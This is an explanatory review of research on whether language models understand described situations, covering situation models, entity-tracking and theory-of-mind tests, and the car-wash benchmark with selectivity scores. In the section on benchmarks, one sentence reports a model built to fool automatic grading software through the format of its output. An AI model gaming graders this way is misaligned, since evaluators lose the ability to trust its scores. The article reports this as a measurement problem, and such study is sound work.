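# Do language models understand the situations their text describes? The tests and what they show

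## What it means to understand the situation a text describes

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and they write by making these predictions repeatedly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Language models can write fluently about almost any scene, rule or fact, and researchers in AI and cognitive science disagree about how they do it. Their fluency may rest on some representation of the things they describe, or only on a very detailed record of which words tend to go together. Understanding what a text describes is different from situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is running in a test.

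Suppose a short passage says that Ana keeps a key in a tin box that holds nothing else, and that on Monday she takes the key out, puts it in her coat pocket and closes the lid. Anyone who reads this knows that the box is now empty, although the word "empty" doesn't appear. The reader also knows that the key will go where the coat goes, and that a brother who was out on Monday would probably still look in the box. If the box had also held a ring, it would not be empty now, but the other conclusions would still be true.

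McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, define understanding a situation roughly as constructing a representation of it that captures the objects involved, their properties and relations, how they interact and what results. They give this example: "John spread jam on some bread. The knife had been dipped in poison." Readers conclude that the bread is now poisonous and that John is in danger if he eats it, though neither sentence connects the knife with the jam. A silent film could convey the same events, so these conclusions depend on the events rather than the English wording. The definition allows the representation to be incomplete or wrong, as people's often are.

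### Wording and situation in human readers

Psychologists call a representation of this kind a situation model. It covers the people, objects, places, causes and goals a text describes, rather than the text's wording. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) recounts that until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought readers understood a text by building a mental copy of it. Two books published in 1983, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, proposed that readers also represent the situation the text describes. A situation model differs from general knowledge, such as the usual order of events in a restaurant, because it represents a particular case, like one lunch where a customer forgot her wallet.

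The classic evidence comes from a 1972 experiment, which predates the term. John Bransford, J. Richard Barclay and Jeffery Franks had people listen to sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Later the listeners saw a version that ended in "it" instead of "them", and many wrongly recognised it as the sentence they had heard. Other listeners heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log, and they rarely made the same mistake. Both swaps change the wording in the same way, so the difference in memory came from the layout the sentences describe. A fish beneath turtles that sit on a log is also beneath the log, but a fish beneath turtles that sit beside a log is not.

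This experiment appears in nearly every account of the subject, but few replications are on record. FORRT's *Sentence memory*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists only one, a Bulgarian version by Rachev from 2025. Rachev found no significant effect of the kind Bransford's group reported, and the atlas classes the outcome as uninformative. The case for situation models does not depend on the turtle experiment, though. Arthur Glenberg and colleagues gave people stories in which John either put on his sweatshirt before going jogging or took it off. Two sentences later the word "sweatshirt" appeared, and people took longer to recognise it if John had left the sweatshirt behind, even though both versions had mentioned it equally far back in the text.

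Zwaan and Radvansky sort the contents of a situation model into five dimensions: space, time, cause, goal and protagonist. They show how a reader builds one using a short story in which Peter, anxious about a draft, takes the elevator to the fifth floor to see his professor and knocks on the office door. From the first sentence, the reader sets up an entry for Peter, puts him in a building and places the event in the past. The next sentence begins with "He", which the reader takes to mean Peter because no other man has been mentioned. It also introduces a goal and a second person, the professor, and most readers will infer that Peter is a student. Since no word marks a new time or place, the reader leaves both unchanged. When Peter knocks and the professor looks up, the reader adds a causal link between the two events. The more dimensions a new event shares with the relevant parts of the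 existing model, the easier it is to absorb. If Peter stops to chat with a fellow student before reaching his goal, the reader keeps the visit to the professor in mind until it happens. Later work extended the idea beyond reading, and *From Words to Worlds*, a review of twenty-five years of this research, covers films, comics and everyday events.

People do not build such models for every purpose. Murray Singer and Michael Halldorson found that readers normally answer "Do dentists require appointments?" faster after reading that Terry phoned the dentist because of his dental health than after reading that he phoned because of his bill. The difference disappeared when the experimenters told people to proofread. Zwaan and Radvansky also concluded in 1998 that there was no strong evidence that readers keep track of space unless someone asks them to.

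Even when people read for meaning, their understanding can be rough. When asked "How many of each type of animal did Moses take on the ark?", most people answer "two" and overlook that the ark was Noah's. Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension*, collect many such cases and argue that readers build a representation only as good as the task requires. After reading "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", most people will agree that Mary bathed the baby, though the grammar rules this out. Even with little time pressure, a large share of college students who heard "the dog was bitten by the man" named the wrong party as the biter. They seem to have assumed that the first noun names the doer, which is true of most English sentences but not this one.

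It is not settled how general this is. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, started from 531 works that cite the original 2002 proposal and found only 21 that tested its claims directly on healthy adults, with mixed results. In one of them, Czech readers made more errors after misleading sentences even on questions unrelated to the misreading, perhaps only because such sentences are hard. Even so, a model's wrong answer means little until people have tried the same item. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, mention that GPT-2, an early model, had appeared to have a particular weakness in grammar until a second look showed that it made its errors on sentences that people also found difficult.

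### How a language model produces text

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes how a language model processes text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "This is preposterous!" might become six tokens, three of them fragments of "preposterous". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, usually between ten and a hundred. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens, so the numbers for "it" can depend on a box mentioned several sentences earlier. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

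During training, the model processes part of a text, such as "Ana closed the", and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, slightly to make that token more probable. This process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, such as examples of helpful answers. Many also train it to produce responses that people rate highly.

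To generate text, the software picks one token from the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. It can pick the most probable token every time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question may get different answers. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this reasoning becomes part of the text used to predict later tokens. Researchers can also test a model without having it generate an answer. They take two candidate answers, such as "The box is empty" and "The box is full", multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens in each, and see which product is higher. In practice they add the logarithms of the probabilities, so the measure is called log-probability.

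This arrangement gives a model two places to hold information. The information about Ana's key is in context, meaning the text the model is processing when it answers, and it is gone when that text is gone. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is in the weights as a result of training, so no prompt has to contain it. Someone can change what is in context by typing a sentence, but changing the weights takes further training or direct editing, which Mahowald and colleagues point out is awkward. For example, an edit that records a new president of the United States must also make the old one a former president and leave most other facts unchanged, an update people can make after hearing one sentence.

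What a test measures depends on whether the model could get the answer from the prompt or from its training. If a story takes place in Paris and the question asks for the capital of France, a correct answer is no evidence that the model used the story. To test whether a model can use a fact it learned in training, the experimenter must keep that fact out of the prompt.

### Two hypotheses that fit the same answers

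Suppose a model is given the passage about Ana and answers that the box is empty. On the pattern hypothesis, it has continued a pattern of wording from its training texts, where descriptions of someone taking the only thing out of a container often came before words like "empty". On the concept hypothesis, it has represented the box, the key and the relation between them, updated the relation when the key moved, and used the result to answer. Both hypotheses concern what the model does, so tests can provide evidence for or against them without settling the philosophical dispute over whether text alone can carry meaning.

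Training a model to predict text puts some pressure on it to represent the situations the text describes, and not only patterns in the words. In an example from McClelland and colleagues, John leaves some beer in a cooler and goes off to play volleyball. While he is away, someone takes the beer out, and when he comes back and opens the cooler, he finds that the beer is *gone*. If the person took the ice instead, the beer is *warm*. The two stories form a minimal pair, which is two items that differ in one small edit that changes the correct answer. To predict the last word well in both, and in every similar story with any amount of text in between, it would help a model to represent the cooler and what is in it. Training does not guarantee such representations, because a simpler rule may predict nearly as well on the texts that actually occur.

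Mahowald and colleagues describe the gap as one between formal competence, a command of the rules and regularities of a language, and functional competence, the ability to use the language for something. For example, the models they review had learned the form of the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax was better, they could still have trouble concluding that the semantics was better too. Those models are old now, and their failure is weak evidence about current ones. But because a model could have formal competence without functional competence, fluent text alone cannot count as evidence of understanding.

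The two hypotheses are also less distinct than they sound. Chang and Bergen describe many model errors as patterns that the model has generalised too far or not far enough. A model might answer "empty" whenever someone takes something out of a container, even if other things are still inside, or it might be right about boxes but wrong about soup tureens. A pattern general enough to give correct answers for every container and every kind of removal would be hard to distinguish from a concept. The same question applies to people. *Constructing causal stories* (2026) reports three experiments that compared a causal mental model with a simple mapping from features to outcomes, and people's errors of memory and prediction fitted the causal account better.

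Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers report scores, mostly cannot distinguish between the hypotheses, partly because models can memorise long stretches of their training data. Mahowald and colleagues warn that a model trained on the test sentences, or on very similar ones, will get a highly inflated score. When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders often cannot check whether this has happened.

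The other reason is the shortcut, a surface cue that gives the right answer on ordinary test items without use of the concept under test. A common exercise asks whether one sentence follows from another. In many collections, the sentences that follow also share most of their words with the original, so a model can score well by counting shared words. This method fails on a pair like "The lawyer thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the lawyer", where every word matches but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Mahowald and colleagues note that performance may drop to chance once researchers remove such cues. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) describes a cruder case, a model built to fool automatic grading software through the format of its output.

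A higher benchmark score does not by itself show understanding, because answers that a model memorised or reached by a shortcut also count as correct. *Line Goes Up?* argues that a benchmark is useful only to the extent that its results carry over to other tasks. These include out-of-distribution tasks, which differ in a relevant way from those in the training data, and familiar tasks with added noise, a new format or irrelevant information. In a December 2025 talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observed that AI systems beat people on many benchmarks but still struggle on real tasks that require the same abilities. She partly blamed the field's neglect of experimental methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals.

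### What a good test contains

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. In fact, his owner was unknowingly giving him subtle cues. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) uses the case as a warning to AI researchers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed the problem by having people ask Hans questions they didn't know the answers to. A horse that could do arithmetic would still have answered correctly, but Hans failed. Simply giving him more sums would never have revealed this, because he would have got those right as well.

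A test of a language model needs the same kind of condition. Suppose the rival explanation is that the model answers "empty" whenever the text contains a phrase like "took the key out".

| Passage | Answer from the phrase alone | Answer from the state of the box |
|---|---|---|
| The box held only a key. Ana took the key out. | Empty | Empty |
| The box held a key and a ring. Ana took the key out. | Empty | A ring |
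| The box held only a key. Ana took the key out, then put it back. | Empty | A key |
| The box held only a key. Ana went to the drawer and took the key out of that. | Empty | A key |

The plain version of the story cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same answer, and ordinary benchmarks contain many items like it. The other versions can distinguish them, but they rule out only this one rival explanation. A model might have another pattern for "put it back", and the experimenter would then have to write an item on which that pattern fails too.

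The material must also be new to the model. Invented names and objects help, as do unpublished items. Putting new nouns in an old puzzle is a weaker safeguard, since a model may only need to insert them into a familiar answer if the puzzle appeared many times in its training data. A test also needs many items and several phrasings, because one striking conversation, good or bad, is almost no evidence. Mahowald and colleagues warn against relying on single examples, and Chang and Bergen found that models of similar size and design had fairly consistent average scores but unpredictable responses to particular inputs.

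A control is a comparison that shows whether the result came from the ability being tested or from something else in the task. Changing Ana's name should not change the answer. If it does, the model is responding to something other than the box. A model can say what the box is made of without tracking the key, so if it gets that question wrong, it has a more general problem with the passage.

Controls protect against unfair failures as much as undeserved passes. Researchers first concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, because the dogs did badly when an experimenter carried a reward behind a screen in a container and left the reward there. Voudouris and colleagues explain that the dogs were following the container, and that later studies with other methods suggest they do have the ability. Language models have had similar trouble with long sums. They receive numbers as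 tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token while a rarer one is split into arbitrary pieces. When researchers reduced that problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly, so the earlier scores partly reflected how the software split the digits.

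## Tracking people and objects through a story

The story of Ana's tin box has only one key to follow. Researchers use longer stories to test entity tracking, the ability to follow the location and state of things through a text. A typical item describes a few objects being moved around and ends with a question about where one of them is. Some of the moves are implied rather than stated.

Suppose a story reads: "Ben puts a ring and a stamp in a blue tin. He moves the ring to a drawer. Then he empties the tin into a bag." The stamp moves in the last sentence, which doesn't mention it.

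| After this sentence | Ring | Stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Ben puts a ring and a stamp in a blue tin. | Tin | Tin |
| He moves the ring to a drawer. | Drawer | Tin |
| Then he empties the tin into a bag. | Drawer | Bag |

The simplest recency shortcut is to answer with the last place mentioned in the story. That gives "bag" for both objects, which is wrong for the ring. A better shortcut is to answer with the last place mentioned together with the object. That gives "drawer" for the ring, which is right, and "tin" for the stamp, which is wrong. A model could pass a test that asked only about the stamp by using the first shortcut, or one that asked only about the ring by using the second.

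### From missing dogs to numbered boxes

To track an object, a model must first recognize that the story contains it. A sentence about the dog's red collar makes sense after "Arthur owns a dog" but not after "Arthur doesn't own a dog", because only the first introduces a dog. In *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, Schuster and Linzen (2022) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on this distinction. They used sentences such as "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat" and compared the probability of a continuation about the dog with that of a continuation about the cat.

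People chose the sensible continuation for almost every item. The models usually did better than chance, and GPT-3 did best, but their preferences often changed when the experimenters swapped the animals or put the negative clause first. In more than half of cases, the smallest version of GPT-2 preferred the same continuation in all four arrangements, whichever animal John owned. The problem also appeared in text the models wrote. More than a fifth of GPT-3's continuations referred to something that did not exist in the story, such as a bag that Chris had failed to knit.

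Nothing changes in those sentences. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, wanted to test whether models can follow changes. They had found a flaw in an earlier set of puzzles about beakers of coloured liquid. In 87.6% of the cases, the beaker in question either had not changed or ended up empty, and a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" is enough to show that a beaker is empty.

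Their replacement task has seven numbered boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects. A program fills the boxes at random and then applies up to 12 random operations, which put an object in a box, remove one or move one to another box. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains", and its answer counts as correct only if it lists every object in that box and no others. Because the program chooses at random, a model can't infer what a box contains from what it has learned about ordinary life.

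GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a smaller model from Google, mostly repeated what the boxes held at the start. GPT-3.5 did better than a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned with the box, and after seven changes to a box it still listed the contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases. It did only slightly worse when the examples in its prompt used different words from the test. It had more trouble when some instructions said to move the "contents" of one box to another without listing them. It still beat the baseline after a few changes, but its accuracy soon fell towards the baseline as the changes added up.

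GPT-3.5 had trained on a large amount of program code, and GPT-3 mostly on ordinary text. Writing correct code requires keeping track of the values of variables, so code could plausibly teach a model to track objects. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this idea by comparing pairs of models in which one had further training on code. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, the extra code clearly helped at 13 billion and 70 billion parameters but made little difference at 7 billion. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help.

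The best model tested was correct on 64.9% of the boxes that had changed at least once. Changed and unchanged boxes were scored separately because a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other. The older Llama 7B was correct on 97.9% of the unchanged boxes but only 4.3% of the changed ones. By 2024, entity tracking seemed to require either a large model trained on a lot of code or a smaller one trained on about four times as much.

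### Stories about tidying a room

The box task reads more like a computer program than a story. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) suspected that this format partly explained the earlier results. They also noted that nobody had compared models with people. They wrote templates for short stories in which someone tidies her room, and a program filled in the names, objects and places. In one story, Sophia puts a key in a basket and notices a photo there. She moves the key to a box and then the photo to a bag. The key is in the box, but the last place named is the bag.

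The stories have five levels of complexity. At the first, one object goes into one place, and at the second, it moves once. The third has two objects and three places, the fourth has three of each, and the fifth has four of each. People took only the first four levels, because a pilot study had shown that the fourth was already hard for them. At the higher levels, Drożdż and Heilbron also varied which object they asked about, to separate the effect of complexity from that of how recently the story had mentioned the object.

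The experimenters used two kinds of question. For the explicit question, the person or model completed a sentence such as "The key is in the ..." with a place. The implicit question gave two possible continuations of the story, such as Sophia later taking the key out of the box or out of the bag. People picked one, and for models the experimenters compared the log-probabilities of the two.

People were right 75.3% of the time on the explicit question and 79.3% on the implicit one. Between the first and fourth levels, their accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on the explicit question and from 89.0% to 76.0% on the implicit one. This decline remained after the analysis controlled for the object's position in the story, and position itself had no significant effect, so people were not just remembering the latest move.

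On the implicit question, accuracy in the Pythia family of open models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 89.6% at 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter version performed about as well as people. Complexity also reduced accuracy in a second family, OLMo 2, by 18 points across the levels at 1 billion parameters and by 7 points at 13 billion. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored near the maximum at every level on both kinds of question.

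On the explicit question, the small models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions scored no better than chance. The fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 scored 55.3% at 1 billion parameters and 65.6% at 13 billion, both below the human average, and 93.5% at 32 billion. Fine-tuning did not improve performance on the implicit question, however, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that fine-tuning helps a model express what it can already track. If so, the claim of human-level tracking at 410 million parameters depends on whether comparing probabilities is a fair measure.

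A model might also have answered "box" because keys are often in boxes. To check this, the experimenters replaced the objects with invented words, such as "kel" for "key", and with things people don't put away, such as a kidney, a volcano or happiness. The models gave the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower, so the substitution did affect them, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original. This is good evidence that the models were not relying on what they had learned about particular objects.

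It does not rule out a shortcut based on the form of the stories. Whenever an object moves, the text names both the object and its destination. In each of the eleven example stories for the explicit question, the answer is the last place the text says someone put the object. A model could find this place without representing anything else in the room. Such a model would fail on Ben's stamp, because the sentence in which the stamp moves doesn't mention it.

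The implicit question has another weakness, which matters more for the small models. In at least three of the published examples, the wrong ending names a place the story never mentioned. A model that simply favours words already in the story would get these right.

### Whether the models really do better than people

The human participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to read and answer the question, whereas a model can draw on every word of the story while it answers. Kim and Schuster had raised this problem about their box task and suggested that a proper comparison would let people reread the text. Kim and Schuster themselves had no trouble with the task when they could reread it.

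People also made mistakes on more than one in ten of the easiest stories, in which someone puts a single object in a single place. Lapses of attention seem a more likely cause than failure to understand, since the participants were adults paid to work through 46 stories under time pressure. The models' lead is therefore partly due to these lapses.

Drożdż and Heilbron excluded participants who scored below 50% on a task, which left 41 of 48 for the explicit question and 43 for the implicit one. Excluding them raised the human average, so it cannot explain why the large models outscored people.

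The result is narrower than the title suggests. On short, templated stories in which only locations change, large models are more accurate than people working under time pressure. Drożdż and Heilbron do not claim human-level comprehension of longer texts, and they mention that much larger models still do worse than people at finding plot holes. They also cannot say whether training on code is necessary, since both families of small models had some code in their training data. They do show that a model can do well on this kind of story with far fewer parameters, and far less code, than results on the box task had suggested.

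### A shortcut that survived the box task

The original box task has only one object of each kind. Once the text says "Remove the jar from Box 2", a model can answer correctly by never mentioning the jar again, whichever box the question is about. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found signs of this rule in the internal activity of several models, then wrote new test items on which the rule fails.

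| New item | Code Llama 13B wrongly drops the object | Llama 3.1 70B wrongly drops the object |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text says to remove the hat from Box 0. | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill. The text removes the pill from Box 0. | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

The hat item is odd because the text describes removing something from a box that doesn't contain it, and a human reader might think the box number was a mistake. The pill item isn't confusing, but the larger model still lost track of the second pill about a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 70B is a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, which scored close to the maximum on the tidying stories. Those stories never repeat an object or remove one entirely, so they could not have exposed this error.

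These models had to answer directly, whereas a chain of thought lets a model record each change. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) compared kinds of written reasoning on questions about people's beliefs and the locations of objects. Models that wrote out the full state after each step were right 86.6% of the time. Models that restated each line and noted only the local change were right 43.8% of the time. They wrote nearly as much, so the benefit came from recording the full state rather than from the extra text alone.

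Even with a chain of thought, models do not always follow events in order. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that add up each person's moves separately. This gives the right answer when each move is a number of steps forwards or backwards, but not when two people swap places, because the result then depends on where the other person is at that moment. The weaker models lost track on the swaps.

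### What the characters believe

Readers sometimes also have to keep track of what a story's characters know, as with Ana's brother and the missing key. Theory of mind is the psychological term for the ability to work out what others believe, know or want. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief story.

In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. When John comes home, he will look for the cat in the basket. Asking where he will look is a harder test than asking where the cat is, because the last-named place and the cat's real location are both wrong answers. But a model can pass by naming the first place the cat was put, and stories of this kind are common in textbooks and research papers. In another story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it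 contains chocolate.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to language models and concluded that the models had reached the level of children. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), he had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. The newly worded stories still had familiar plots.

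Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, kept the plots of the original stories but changed a detail in each so that the usual answer became wrong. GPT-3.5, which had passed the originals, still gave the usual answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories with the same alterations, in case newer models had trained on Ullman's. They tested the new stories on GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all reasoned before answering.

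| Alteration | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong belief (Ullman) | Average score of the four reasoning models on the new stories (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent. | 95% | 94% |
| Sam cannot read. | 98% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is in the bag. | 97% | 94% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself. | 87% | 88% |
| The cat's containers are transparent. | 94% | 13% |
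| The cat is on the containers, not in them. | 97% | 0% |
| Mark phones John to tell him about the move. | 97% | 100% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat. | 99% | Not reported |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a good average score. Nobody would say a machine had learned to multiply if it could answer 5 × 5 but not 213 × 261, however many easy problems it got right. This is a strong argument against crediting GPT-3.5 with theory of mind, especially given the case of Mark, where the model predicted with near certainty that he thought the cat was still in the place he had just taken it from.

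The individual numbers are less reliable. For the transparent bag, Ullman also tested a sentence about what Sam loves eating, and there GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn. He had at first reported the opposite because an extra space in the prompt changed the result. With models this sensitive to small changes, testing a single wording can make a model look worse than it is as easily as better.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models failed. They used fourteen stories about a transparent container with a misleading label and ran each one twenty times. GPT-4 was right in about 20% of runs, and spelling out that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised the figure to 40%. Adding that she also recognised what was inside raised it to 90%, while a sentence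 of the same length about recognising the label gave only 27%. GPT-4 could evidently use a fact about what the character knew when the text stated it. It was much worse at inferring that someone who looks at a clear container of ice cream will know that it holds ice cream. That inference is much of what the altered story was supposed to test, so GPT-4's failure still counts, though these results help explain it.

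The reasoning models of 2025 mostly no longer have this problem with labels, but they still failed almost completely on the stories with transparent containers and the one with an object placed on top of something. de Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the scene, but the wording may also explain the failures. In Ullman's story about the cat on the box, John looks around the room when he returns. The new version leaves this out and says only that the character enters and doesn't know what happened while he was away. A person could reasonably answer that he will look in the old place first. The experimenters did not give the stories to people, so it is not clear that the models' answers were really mistakes. But in its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" before giving the classic answer, so the familiar plot probably played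 a part.

Stories in which the character's belief is true are a better test of that explanation. In benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues collected, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of true-belief ones. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason before answering, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief ones right. A model that tends to assume characters are mistaken would score like o1-preview, and its false-belief score alone would not reveal that tendency.

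People do not always give the textbook answer either. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story with four containers in which Alice's sister moves Alice's violin and then rearranges the containers. Between 59% and 71% of people's answers favoured the container where Alice had left the violin. GPT-5, when asked to predict these answers, predicted that 80–85% would. It cited research findings in about half of its reasoning traces, but those findings mostly come from simpler stories with two containers. GPT-5 clearly had information about the test as well as the story, so a correct answer on a standard version could come from either.

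Textbook knowledge is less useful to a model when it has to bring about a belief instead of reporting one. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) gave models tasks of this kind, which required planning and action. On the tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above people, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 21 points below them, and two small, older Claude models scored close to zero. A memorised ending is a less plausible explanation for GPT-5's result than for a correct answer about John and the cat.

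A model may still succeed on false-belief stories without using anything specific to reasoning about minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) found that some of the components a model uses for these stories also respond when a photograph no longer matches the scene it shows. This weakens the case for a dedicated theory of mind more than the case that the model represents the situation, because a reader who follows John and the cat also has to keep an outdated version of the room separate from the current one.

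## Noticing an unstated condition that decides the answer

The stories about boxes and rooms describe the events that decide the answer, but people asking for practical advice often leave out the most important fact because they assume everyone knows it. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. He should drive because the car has to be at the car wash, a condition he didn't state.

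### The test of 53 models

The post spread widely, and within days the software company Opper had put the question to 53 models. It published the results on its website in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Opper had a commercial interest in the failures, because it offers tools for giving models extra context, which the article recommends as a remedy. But it made the data from every run available.

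Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 were right. Opper then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 were never right, and the other 15 were right some of the time. Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reason, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

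These results do not follow the usual ranking of models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and smaller model, was always right, while GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten and GPT-5.2 was never right. Some models also gave odd reasons. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them would pollute more than the drive. On all ten later tries, it gave the same argument but recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking even after mentioning that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash.

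Answers also changed between tests. GLM-5 had been right eight times out of ten, but it wrongly chose walking in a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*. In that poll, 36 of 49 models chose walking.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question online with the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better. The people who chose walking may not have read the question closely, just as most people don't closely read the one about Moses and the ark.

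### Separating attention from caution

A model may answer "drive" to the car wash question because it has registered that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to pick the safer or more thorough option whenever a question offers one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that the question cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict "drive".

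They solve this by pairing each question with one in which the condition no longer applies. Suppose the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The user no longer needs the car there, and the distance is so short that the sensible answer is to walk. A model will change its answer if it had recognized why the car was needed, but will say "drive" again if it was only being cautious.

The score for a pair uses two proportions. The first, p_A, is how often the model chooses driving when the condition applies. The second, p_R, is how often it chooses driving after the condition has been removed. In other scenarios, "driving" stands for whichever action the condition requires. Li and colleagues define selectivity as the difference between the two:

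S = p_A − p_R

The model is right on the first question with probability p_A and on the second with probability 1 − p_R. The average of these is its balanced accuracy, which can also be written in terms of S:

Balanced accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

On the set of pairs described below, Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, so its selectivity was 0.82 and its balanced accuracy was 0.91. A model that always answers "drive" has a p_A and p_R of 1.00, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing. Both models would get a perfect score on an ordinary test, which contains only questions where the condition applies.

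Subtracting balanced accuracy from p_A shows how far an ordinary test flatters a model:

p_A − balanced accuracy = (p_R − (1 − p_A)) / 2

Here 1 − p_A is how often the model misses a condition that applies, and p_R is how often it acts on a condition that doesn't apply. An ordinary test gives too high a score to any model that makes the second mistake more often than the first. For Claude Opus 4.6, the difference is (0.18 − 0) / 2, or 0.09.

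### Which conditions models miss

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues first built a broad set of 500 questions called HOB, short for Heuristic Override Benchmark. Each scenario combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of unstated condition:

| Kind of condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Presence: something must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash |
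| Capability: the chosen means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot |
| Validity: a precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive |
| Scope: the place must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres |
| Procedure: a step or time window must be met | The shop may be closed |

Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the questions where the condition applied. They averaged 61.5% on presence conditions, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% on the other kinds. The question that spread on social media was of this hardest kind, so it makes models look worse at practical advice than they generally are. In nineteen scenarios with three versions each, average accuracy also rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the cue became weaker, for example when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres.

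When the question no longer contained the condition, average accuracy was 73.9%, which suggests that some of the earlier correct answers came from caution. HOB could not establish this, because an AI judge graded the responses and the two versions of a question differed in length by about ten words on average, so other differences in wording might have changed the answer.

The second set, CORE-100, contains 100 scenarios in which one small edit removes the condition. In one, the word "couch" becomes "lamp", and a lamp is light enough to carry. Five people rated each version. A scenario stayed only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed that answer. Two more people checked that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 made it into the final set. A version of the car wash scenario failed these checks.

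Ten models then chose between two labelled options, seven times for each version. The table gives results for some of these models and for the human raters.

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
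| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
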